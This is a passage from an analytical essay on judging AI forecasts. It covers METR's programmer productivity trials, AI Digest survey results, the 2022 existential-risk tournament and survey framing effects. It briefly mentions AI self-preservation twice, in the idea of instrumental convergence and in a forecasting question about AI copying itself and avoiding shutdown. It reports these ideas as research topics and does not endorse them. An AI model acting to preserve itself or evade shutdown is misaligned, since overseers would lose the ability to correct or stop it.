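It is also somewhat unclear what the scenario claimed. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that its timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that adding detail makes a story less likely to come true. So the scenario combined one author's central guess about timing with many specifics that nobody expected to all be right. If progress continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, its final phase would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

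### Effects outside the tests

Practical help is harder to forecast than a test score, and much harder to measure. The best evidence on professionals comes from the trial of experienced programmers mentioned earlier, which METR ran between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers, who brought 246 real tasks from large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers defined the effect as

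*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, forecast before each task | −24% |
| The developers, estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

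The outside experts got the direction wrong even though they had a detailed description of the study and could earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate answer. The developers also got the direction wrong, although they were good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times.

The sample was small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 percent. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and the developers' deep familiarity with the code. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up its output. The researchers warn against generalising to newer tools or to programmers starting on unfamiliar code.

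In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first study (interval: 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less for new recruits (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly refuse to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. Since the missing tasks are likely to be those where AI helps most, METR thinks the true saving is probably larger.

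The experts' forecast of a 38 percent saving was therefore badly wrong for the tools of early 2025, but it lies at the edge of the range for the returning developers a few months later. The experts may have correctly predicted the direction of the technology but expected the progress too soon, though the follow-up data is too weak to establish this.

Revenue forecasts, by contrast, were too low. The median forecaster in the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The outcome was $30.4 billion, a progress ratio of 2.3. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure for the end of 2024 was probably about $6.4 billion. That doesn't explain the whole miss, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple,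 and Epoch AI points out that even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion. *AI 2027* was also slightly low on revenue, predicting $18 billion for the leading company when OpenAI reached about $20 billion, although it predicted faster progress than occurred on most other measures. In a later reply on the blog Second Thoughts, the scenario's graders said that revenue had since moved further ahead of their prediction.

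The same survey respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.45 percent. The figure rose to only 0.625 percent, for a progress ratio of 0.1.

The survey's questions about OpenAI's risk ratings were its nearest equivalent to a warning. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that the company would raise its cybersecurity rating from "Low" to "Medium", a 65 percent chance that it would do the same for model autonomy, and a 30 percent chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "Medium" to "High". OpenAI raised all three ratings. A fourth question, on persuasion, lapsed when OpenAI dropped that category. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent every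 time.

Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much AI could help non-experts with biological and chemical threats. That may be true, but this question is weak evidence for it. One "yes" proves little against a forecast of 30 percent. The question was also about what rating OpenAI would give its own models, so the company decided the outcome and could have raised the rating purely as a precaution. Forecasters who gave 30 percent may have misjudged the technology, the company's caution or both. Independent tests of the underlying ability are a better guide, and the worked case on biology covers the forecasts scored against such tests.

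### Do people underrate test scores and overrate practical help?

The scored results support part of the common view that AI models improve on tests as fast as optimists predict but become useful only as fast as sceptics predict. If the whole view were right, readers could adjust for it in any warning by assuming that the next model will score higher on tests, and be less useful, than forecasters expect.

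| | Forecast too low | Forecast too high |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | The tournament's four AI outcomes; Cybench; OSWorld; LiveCodeBench Pro | SWE-bench Verified; the pace of *AI 2027* |
| Effects on people and markets | AI company revenue | Help for experienced programmers; help for novices in the laboratory; public concern |

There is fairly strong evidence that generalists underestimate progress on test scores. They did so in 2022 and, according to Sarma and colleagues, in both years of Steinhardt's contests. The evidence is weaker for people immersed in the subject. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, forecast scores that were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, while her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low. She notes that this is the reverse of the usual pattern. The direction of the error evidently depends on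 who is forecasting, so a rule such as "add 20 points to any forecast" would have made her forecasts worse.

The claim about practical help rests on two trials, one of programmers and one of laboratory novices. In both, the experts expected a clear benefit, but the researchers measured none. Both trials used 2025 systems, and the METR follow-up suggests such findings can go out of date within a year.

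Revenue is the most obvious counterexample, and it refutes the broad claim that forecasters overrate AI's impact outside the laboratory. It is weak evidence against the narrower claim that they overrate how much AI helps with a given task, because it measures what customers pay and not how much the product helps them. People who wrongly believe that AI saves them time, as the programmers in METR's first trial did, would happily renew a subscription.

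### Why one fast year is not four surprises

The superforecasters' results on the tournament's AI questions look damning if we multiply them. If the four outcomes were independent, the probability that all of them would happen was

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003,

or about 0.003 percent. That is one chance in roughly 32,000, and anyone who saw such an event would conclude that the forecasters had misunderstood AI completely.

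However, independence is a poor assumption here, because it would mean that a very high score on MATH gave no reason to expect better results at the Mathematical Olympiad. At the other extreme, the outcomes could be fully dependent, so that whenever the least likely one happens, the others happen too. The probability of all four is then the probability of the least likely, 2.3 percent, or one in 43. The two answers differ by a factor of more than 700, although the forecasts and outcomes are the same.

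The truth is somewhere in between, because the four outcomes share causes. Better training methods and more computing power raise scores on many tests at once. Suppose that a forecaster sees a 5 percent chance that AI progress will be fast across the board. If it is, each of the four outcomes has an 80 percent chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a 5 percent chance. The forecaster should then give each outcome

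0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75 percent,

which is close to the superforecasters' average of 9.7. The probability of all four is

0.05 × 0.8⁴ + 0.95 × 0.05⁴ ≈ 2 percent.

Multiplying the four probabilities of 8.75 percent as if they were independent would have given 0.006 percent, about 350 times too small.

Most of the surprise comes from the first result, which has a 9 percent chance beforehand. Once it has happened, fast progress looks much more likely, and the chance of the second result rises to 39 percent. The third has a 75 percent chance after the first two, and the fourth has an 80 percent chance after the first three. The last two results would hardly surprise a forecaster who had updated on the earlier ones, so counting them as two further failures would be unfair.

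Statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent questions a set of related ones is worth. If *n* questions have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, then

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

In the example, *ρ* is about 0.33, so the four questions provide about as much information as two independent ones. If *ρ* were 0.8, they would provide as much as 1.2. Adding more AI benchmarks from the same years would not help much, since at a correlation of 0.33 even an unlimited number of them provides only as much information as three independent questions. A few questions from other years or fields would be more informative.

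Even under full dependence, the superforecasters gave what happened a probability of only 2.3 percent. That is still some evidence that they judged badly, but weaker evidence than if the outcomes were independent. Dependence matters even more for the domain experts, whose four probabilities multiply to 0.2 percent but give a joint probability of 8.6 percent under full dependence. Events with an 8.6 percent probability will sometimes happen even when forecasters have made no mistake.

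Errors in forecasts of the same result are not independent, even when many people make the forecasts. About 130 people gave ranges for Cybench in the AI Digest survey, but there was only one Cybench result, and everyone who expected slow progress on it was wrong for the same reason.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

Although the domain experts did better on AI, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference between them and the superforecasters over all 38 resolved questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Part of the reason is that the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Both groups expected climate technology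 to advance faster than it did. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

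Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, the difference between the middle of the ranking and the bottom 3 percent. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so their success doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the AI results. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

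Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risk to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. Similarly, Lifland (2026), in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, reports that participants in the AI Digest survey who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

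This kind of comparison is difficult because one unexpectedly fast period makes everyone who expected fast progress look skilled, whatever their reasons. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and the domain experts gave it 9 percent.

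## Testing whether forecasters lacked information

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected much less of AI than it achieved, possibly because they lacked some important fact. After any wrong forecast, it is easy to find a fact the forecaster lacked, so to test this explanation an evaluator has to name the fact, establish who could have known it on the day of the forecast, and find out whether it would have changed the forecast.

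### Whether the fact existed, and who could see it

Forecasters lack some facts because the events have not happened yet. In 2022 no AI system had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the forecasters had to predict when one would, and more disclosure could not have given them the answer.

Other facts exist but are private. The tournament asked about the cost of training the most expensive AI systems, and the superforecasters' median estimate for 2024 was $35 million. In 2023 the blog Astral Codex Ten cited a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. OpenAI has said that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was running, and it released the model in March 2023. If the leak was accurate, OpenAI had already spent more than the superforecasters' median estimate for 2024, and only insiders knew the cost.

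Forecasters can also miss information that is already public. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that this happened in the AI Digest survey, which they organised. They told respondents that the best score on Cybench, a set of security competition tasks, was 35 percent, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1 model. The median forecast was 62 percent, 27 points above the score respondents were given, and the actual result was 82 percent. If respondents had predicted the same 27-point rise from 45 percent, the median would have been 72 percent, half as far from the result.

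More disclosure by companies is the right response only when the missing fact was private. Overlooking a public fact is a failure of research, in this instance by the organisers rather than the respondents. Whether a fact was private can depend on when a person answered. The institute's result was private until the institute published it, so the evaluator needs the publication date and the date of each answer.

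### Rebuilding the information set

To work out what a forecaster could have known, an evaluator collects the documents that existed on the day of the forecast and sorts them by publication date rather than by the date of the events they describe, because a company may test a model in June and publish the results in September. Web pages such as leaderboards change without notice, so the evaluator should use archived copies. The collection should also include anything the survey organisers told respondents, including mistakes.

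Economists have long done this for forecasts of growth and inflation. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues studied surveys that professional forecasters complete late in each quarter, when they know the previous quarter's economic output and the previous month's unemployment rate. Statistical agencies often revise their output figures later, so the researchers used the first published versions. The revised figures include information that nobody had when the forecasts were made.

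Private facts have to be pieced together afterwards from leaks, staff accounts and company reports, and they belong in a separate file. That file is the right standard for judging a company's own forecasters, who could have known those facts at the time, but not for judging outsiders. Outsiders did know by late 2024 that the leading companies had unreleased models, so a careful forecaster would have allowed for a surprise without knowing what it would be.

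### Published scores can understate ability

A complete file of documents may still misrepresent what existing models could do. If testers elicit abilities poorly, even a publicly available model may have an ability that no document records.

The number of attempts is a simple example. If a model solves a task on 5 percent of its attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, but one who keeps the best of 16 has a 56 percent chance of recording a success, and with 128 attempts the chance is over 99 percent. The background material for the AI Digest survey included scores based on one attempt and on 128. The best score on RE-Bench, the machine-learning research test, came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the best of 128 half-hour attempts at each task. The best score on the mathematics test FrontierMath was 2 percent, from a preliminary evaluation with one attempt per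 problem. According to the material, o1-preview, which had scored 1 percent, would probably do much better with more attempts.

Allowing more attempts does not always give a fairer measure. Binksmith and colleagues excluded o3's score of 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified because it was the best of five attempts. They reasoned that working engineers generally don't have the hidden tests that identify the successful attempt. So the right number of attempts depends on whether the user can tell when one has worked. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has succeeded, but a novice in a laboratory may have to wait days to learn whether an experiment has worked.

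An evaluator should therefore treat a published score as a minimum for what the model could do. Retesting the old model with better methods would show roughly how much ability the original testers missed, though some of those methods may not have existed at the time. Weak elicitation only partly excuses the forecaster, because someone who took 2 percent as the limit of existing models on FrontierMath had overlooked a warning in the survey's material.

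### Giving forecasters the missing fact

The most direct test is to give forecasters the missing fact and ask them again. People may change their answers simply because someone has asked twice, so the test needs a comparison group that reads something irrelevant. If *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the average answers before and after for the group that received the fact, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are those for the comparison group, then

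effect of the fact = (*T*₂ − *T*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁)

Suppose both groups first forecast a Cybench score of 62 percent. The group that learns about the 45 percent result then raises its forecast to 71, and the comparison group raises its to 63, so the effect of learning the result is 8 points. If the actual score is 82, the missing fact would account for 8 of the 20 points by which the first forecast fell short.

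The evaluator has to assign people to the groups at random, and should mix the fact in with others from the same period. An evaluator who knows the outcome will pick the one fact that turned out to matter, and forecasters who see it alone will infer that it is important.

Even a large change in a forecast after someone learns a missing fact does not prove that their first answer was reasonable. The builder who promised a kitchen in six weeks might say twelve once he learned about the rotten joists. But if his last ten kitchens took twelve weeks with sound joists, six weeks was a poor estimate anyway. To check, the evaluator can give the original file, without the missing fact, to other forecasters who don't know the outcome. If they also say six weeks, the first answer was probably reasonable. An unchanged answer does not prove that the missing fact was unimportant, because the forecaster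 may distrust it or be reluctant to admit a mistake.

Few researchers have run this test on AI warnings by giving forecasters a true fact they lacked. The re-survey of biology forecasters after the laboratory trial, described in the worked case on biology, comes closest. Other studies have given people arguments instead. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers, about 10 percent of those he contacted. He randomly assigned them to read either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a news article that did not mention existential risk. They rated nine statements about AI before and after reading, and their beliefs did not change significantly.

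Field also found what looks like an information gap. About 63 percent of the experts knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The experts who were least worried about AI were also the least familiar with such ideas. Knowing more might make them worry more, but it is equally possible that people who already worry about AI read more about its dangers. The experiment can't settle this, because reading a short passage is a weak substitute for familiarity with a subject.

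Members of the public seem to change their estimates more readily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion about AI. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less, as we'd expect if the talk worked by supplying information. But everyone in the survey had attended the event, and a persuasive speaker might have raised their estimates just as much without telling them anything new. We also don't yet know whether 70 percent is more accurate than 50.

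Organisers can run a simple version of the test before the missing information exists by asking for a conditional forecast. After the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and raised it to 1 percent when asked to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The domain experts' estimate was 3 percent without that assumption, so disagreement about whether such AI would arrive by 2070 explains only part of the gap. However, people may not react to a real event as they predict. The organisers went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Astral Codex Ten reports that most did not change their minds.

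### Before and after the o3 announcement

When a company discloses a fact while a survey is open, a second test is to compare the forecasts made just before the disclosure with those made just after. The AI Digest survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score far above the previous best of 2 percent. The survey's organisers put the score at about 24 percent, allowing for uncertainty about how much o3 cost to run.

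Binksmith and colleagues found that forecasts made after the announcement were generally more optimistic about AI progress, and much more so for FrontierMath. The median FrontierMath forecast before the announcement was below the score o3 had just achieved, even though it was for a date more than a year away. The median for the whole survey was 40 percent. At least half of the earlier respondents answered below 24 percent, so the later respondents' median must have been at least 40 percent, which is at least 16 points above the earlier median. The eventual result was also close to 40 percent, so the earlier median was far too low.

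Respondents were not randomly assigned to answer before or after the announcement, so we can't conclude that it raised forecasts by at least 16 points. They answered when they happened to hear about the survey. For example, some well-known AI researchers shared their own forecasts, which may have attracted their followers.

For example, suppose every respondent is either an optimist who forecasts 50 percent or a sceptic who forecasts 20 percent, and the announcement changes nobody's mind. If optimists make up 40 percent of respondents before the announcement and 70 percent after it, the median forecast rises from 20 to 50 percent and the mean from 32 to 41 percent. A reader could mistake either rise for evidence that people had learned something.

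In the FrontierMath case, some of the shift almost certainly reflected a real change in respondents' views. More than half of the earlier respondents had given forecasts that o3's score, if genuine, showed to be too low, so any of them who accepted the score would have had to revise their forecasts. We don't know how much of the rest of the shift came from a change in who was answering. The organisers published breakdowns by respondents' experience and views on AI risk, but separately from the before-and-after comparison. The question's background material also listed o3's score, so later respondents were probably influenced by seeing a higher number on the page as well as by the news itself.

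To check whether the two groups differed from the start, researchers can compare their answers to a question that the announcement should hardly affect, such as what share of Americans will name technology as the country's top problem. If the later group also gave higher answers to that question, the groups probably did differ. Asking the same people twice would be better still, and the organisers of a standing panel could do this by repeating their questions in the week after a major announcement.

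Neither approach would show whether the earlier forecasts were reasonable. When the best public score was 2 percent, a forecast of 15 or 20 percent for the end of the following year assumed rapid progress. But a forecaster who was certain the score would stay below 20 percent had ignored the possibility of a strong unreleased model, so that certainty was unjustified even before the announcement.

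### Comparing errors with revisions

A third test needs no announcement, only a record of forecasts that people revised before the outcome was known. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed it for economic forecasts. They looked at whether the latest change in a forecast predicts its remaining error:

outcome − new forecast = *α* + *β* × (new forecast − old forecast) + chance

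Here *α* is the part of the error that doesn't depend on the revision, and *β* is the slope. If forecasters use all the available information, *β* should be zero. Suppose instead that when forecasters raise their estimates by 10 points, the outcome tends to be another 10 points higher than the new estimate. Then *β* is 1, which means the forecasters moved in the right direction but not far enough.

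For a group's average forecast, a positive slope can mean that news spreads slowly. Suppose that a fraction *λ* of the group misses each round of news and keeps its old forecast, while everyone else moves to the best available forecast. Then

new average = (1 − *λ*) × best forecast + *λ* × old average

and rearranging gives

best forecast − new average = [*λ* / (1 − *λ*)] × (new average − old average)

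The outcome differs from the best forecast only by chance, so *β* = *λ*/(1 − *λ*). A slope of 1 would mean that half the group had missed the latest news. Nobody in this group has reasoned badly, because those who heard the news responded correctly and the others had no reason to change their forecasts.

The slope means something different for an individual. If a person responds sensibly to the information they have, however little that is, their errors should not be predictable from their own revisions. A negative slope means they overreacted, because when they raise a forecast, the outcome tends to be lower than their new figure.

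One set of forecasts can have a positive slope for the group and a negative slope for individuals. Suppose everyone forecasts a test score of 40 percent, and the result is equally likely to be 30 or 50. Each person then sees a clue that is wrong by 10 points, too high for half of them and too low for the other half. If the result is going to be 50, half see a clue of 60 and half see 40. If it is going to be 30, half see 40 and half see 20. The best response is to move halfway from 40 towards the clue, because anyone who sees 60 can infer that the result will be 50, while a clue of 40 reveals nothing. But suppose that people overreact and move three-quarters of the way. When the result is 50, this happens:

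| | Clue | Revision | New forecast | Outcome minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the group | 60 | +15 | 55 | −5 |
| Other half | 40 | 0 | 40 | +10 |
| Group average | 50 | +7.5 | 47.5 | +2.5 |

When the result is 30, the revisions and errors are the same size with the signs reversed. Across both results, the slope for individuals is −1/3 because those who revised did so too much. The slope for the group average is +1/3 because half the group saw an uninformative clue and did not revise. The average of all the clues was exactly right, but no one had seen them all. If everyone had moved halfway to their clue instead, the individual slope would have been 0 and the group slope 1, so overreaction by individuals hides some of the group's slowness.

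Professional economic forecasts tend to follow this pattern. Bordalo and colleagues examined 22 series of forecasts of growth, unemployment, interest rates and other quantities, some going back to 1968. Individuals usually overreacted to news, while the group averages usually underreacted. In their model, forecasters respond about 50 percent more strongly than they should, the same as in the example. The exceptions included forecasts of short-term interest rates, where individuals underreacted.

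Researchers disagree about what a positive group slope means. Fuhrer (2019), in *Intrinsic expectations persistence*, argues that individual forecasters' records contradict the slow-information explanation. He finds that forecasters stay too close to their own past forecasts, which would be a cognitive bias. A negative individual slope is also ambiguous. Bordalo and colleagues note that forecasters competing in a contest with a single winner may deliberately give too much weight to private information to stand out. The slopes therefore narrow down the possible causes of a miss but don't identify one.

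The test also requires many revised forecasts with known outcomes, but AI forecasting does not have decades of quarterly surveys. Most resolved questions about AI come from the same few years of fast progress, so a single surprise could make the slope positive.

### A long series with no outcome

The Metaculus question of when a "weakly general" AI system will be publicly known looks well suited to this test. Among other things, a single system must pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a mathematics exam for school leavers and learn a particular old video game. People can revise their forecasts at any time, which produces a long series of median dates. In the spring of 2022, when several companies published strong new models, the median moved several years earlier within weeks.

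A few points from such a series are weak evidence that a group keeps underestimating progress. Suppose the median forecasts in four successive years were 2040, 2034, 2030 and 2028. All three revisions are towards an earlier date, but if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go in the same direction one time in four. With six revisions, that chance would fall to about 3 percent. Daily readings don't help much, because most of them repeat the previous day's opinion.

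Forecast errors cannot be calculated until the question resolves. Even then, there will be only one outcome, so every forecast in the series will be judged too early or too late against the same date. The median can also move because new people have joined the crowd.

A forecaster's median date can drift even when their opinion doesn't change. Someone who always thinks there is a 10 percent chance of such a system arriving in the next year will have a median date about six and a half years away. After each year without one, that date moves a year later. An evaluator who mistook this drift for a change of opinion would misjudge what the forecaster had learned.

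### When shared information doesn't close the gap

If disagreements about AI came mainly from unequal information, people who shared what they knew should end up closer together. The 2022 tournament was designed to encourage sharing by rewarding participants for persuading others, but the two sides barely converged. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two sides had similar overall accuracy, so it is unlikely that one side knew much more about everything.

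Karger and colleagues say the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They think participants more likely looked for evidence that confirmed their views, particularly on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They found that the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Those participants also overestimated how worried other people were about long-run AI risk, so they were mistaken about at least one fact that a survey could supply.

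But the participants may not have exchanged much information. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and that efforts to persuade were spread too thinly over 59 questions. In his account, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who did not see how an AI could understand causality. After McCluskey pointed this person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they came to think the problem might be solvable.

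*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to test this possibility. The institute recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

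Even the worried group's small change was not clearly due to the discussions. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. Anyone who compared only their first and last answers would have counted this response to new events as persuasion.

The organisers also asked which future facts would change participants' minds. Suppose a participant gives a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and a 20 percent chance of some reassuring discovery by 2030. Their estimate of catastrophe would fall to 6.2 percent if the discovery happened and rise to 29.7 percent if it didn't. Weighted by their chances, these two estimates must average 25 percent, because someone who expected the news to lower their estimate on average should already have a lower estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues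 used answers like these to calculate how much each fact should be expected to narrow the disagreement.

One of the most useful questions the participants could think of was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. By their own estimates, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so most of their disagreement would remain. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the questions are probably related and that it doesn't know how participants would respond to several answers together, so the combined effect could be larger.

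Most of the disagreement seems to have come from different starting assumptions and standards of evidence rather than a lack of information. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, and the median worried forecaster gave 88 percent. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The worried group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

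The study had only 22 participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly, so missing facts may matter more in other disputes about AI. The result also doesn't show which side judged the evidence badly, because two people can share all their information and still disagree if they started from different assumptions.

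## Testing for cognitive bias in experts and the public

To show cognitive bias, an evaluator has to find either that people with the same information answer differently for a reason that should not matter, such as the wording of the question, or that their errors run in the same direction across many independent questions. A single wrong forecast or a disagreement between well-informed forecasters does not prove that anyone reasoned badly.

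There is little evidence on whether people's AI forecasts tend to be too high or too low. If a person's errors are equally likely to fall on either side, at least nine out of ten will fall on the same side only about 2 percent of the time. But ten errors on related AI questions may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. Lifland gives the AI Digest results of three AI Futures Project staff members who agreed to be named. Each did worst on a benchmark where he had expected too much progress, which suggests that they tend to overestimate the speed of progress. Yet they ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, and did particularly well on Cybench, where most people had expected too little progress.

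### The same question in different words

Surveys allow a cleaner test because organisers can randomly assign question wordings to respondents. In large groups, differences between people, including in what they know, mostly average out, so a big difference between the groups' answers must come from the wording.

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. One random subset estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimated the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the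 date for tasks, but respondents put it 69 years later.

The latest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but respondents answered it in December 2024. The gap was still 56 years, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance that machines can do all tasks | Year with a 50% chance that they can do all occupations | Gap |
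|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both definitions in the survey included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation of labour also requires firms to adopt the machines, which would make the gap reasonable if the survey had asked about adoption. Some respondents may have overlooked the instruction, and Grace and colleagues list this as one possible explanation for the gap.

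The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations may also have causes other than bias. Before answering about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Dwelling on hard cases may have made automating every occupation seem further off. Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. We therefore can't tell from the gap how much of it is due to bias or which date is distorted.

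A second experiment in the 2023 survey is more convincing because the event is identical in both versions. Half the respondents received three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and gave the number of years until the event would be that likely. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and gave the probability of the event happening by each. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. A consistent forecaster would describe the same curve either way. For machines that can do every task, the chance reached 50 percent after 17 years when respondents supplied the years, but after 34 when they supplied the probabilities. Perhaps seeing "50 years" on the form made a long wait seem normal. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

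Survey rounds can still be compared if the wording stays the same. Even the longer of the two waits in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022, which suggests that expectations did move earlier. However, the combined date shifted by 13 years, less than the 17-year effect of the format.

An analyst's choices can also create a difference that no respondent intended. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. The choice between median and mean can also matter, as an older survey shows. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, collected 170 responses in 2012 and 2013 about when machines would have a 50 percent chance of being able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median was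 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few people gave very late dates and nobody could give an equally extreme early date to balance them. Both figures leave out the seven people who answered "never".

### Percentages and one-in-a-million odds

The largest known effect of answer format is on estimates of the risk of human extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on criticisms of the surveys describes an experiment that the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament ran with members of the public. Respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than estimates given when the question was asked in the usual way. Six orders of magnitude would turn 5 percent into 1 in 20 million.

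Neither format gave people any information about the causes of extinction, so at least one set of answers must be badly distorted, but the experiment doesn't show which. A percentage scale encourages whole numbers, so people who mean "very unlikely" may write 1 or 5. Alternatively, the lightning example may have pulled people towards tiny numbers they would not otherwise have considered. An evaluator should hesitate to treat either answer as a firm belief.

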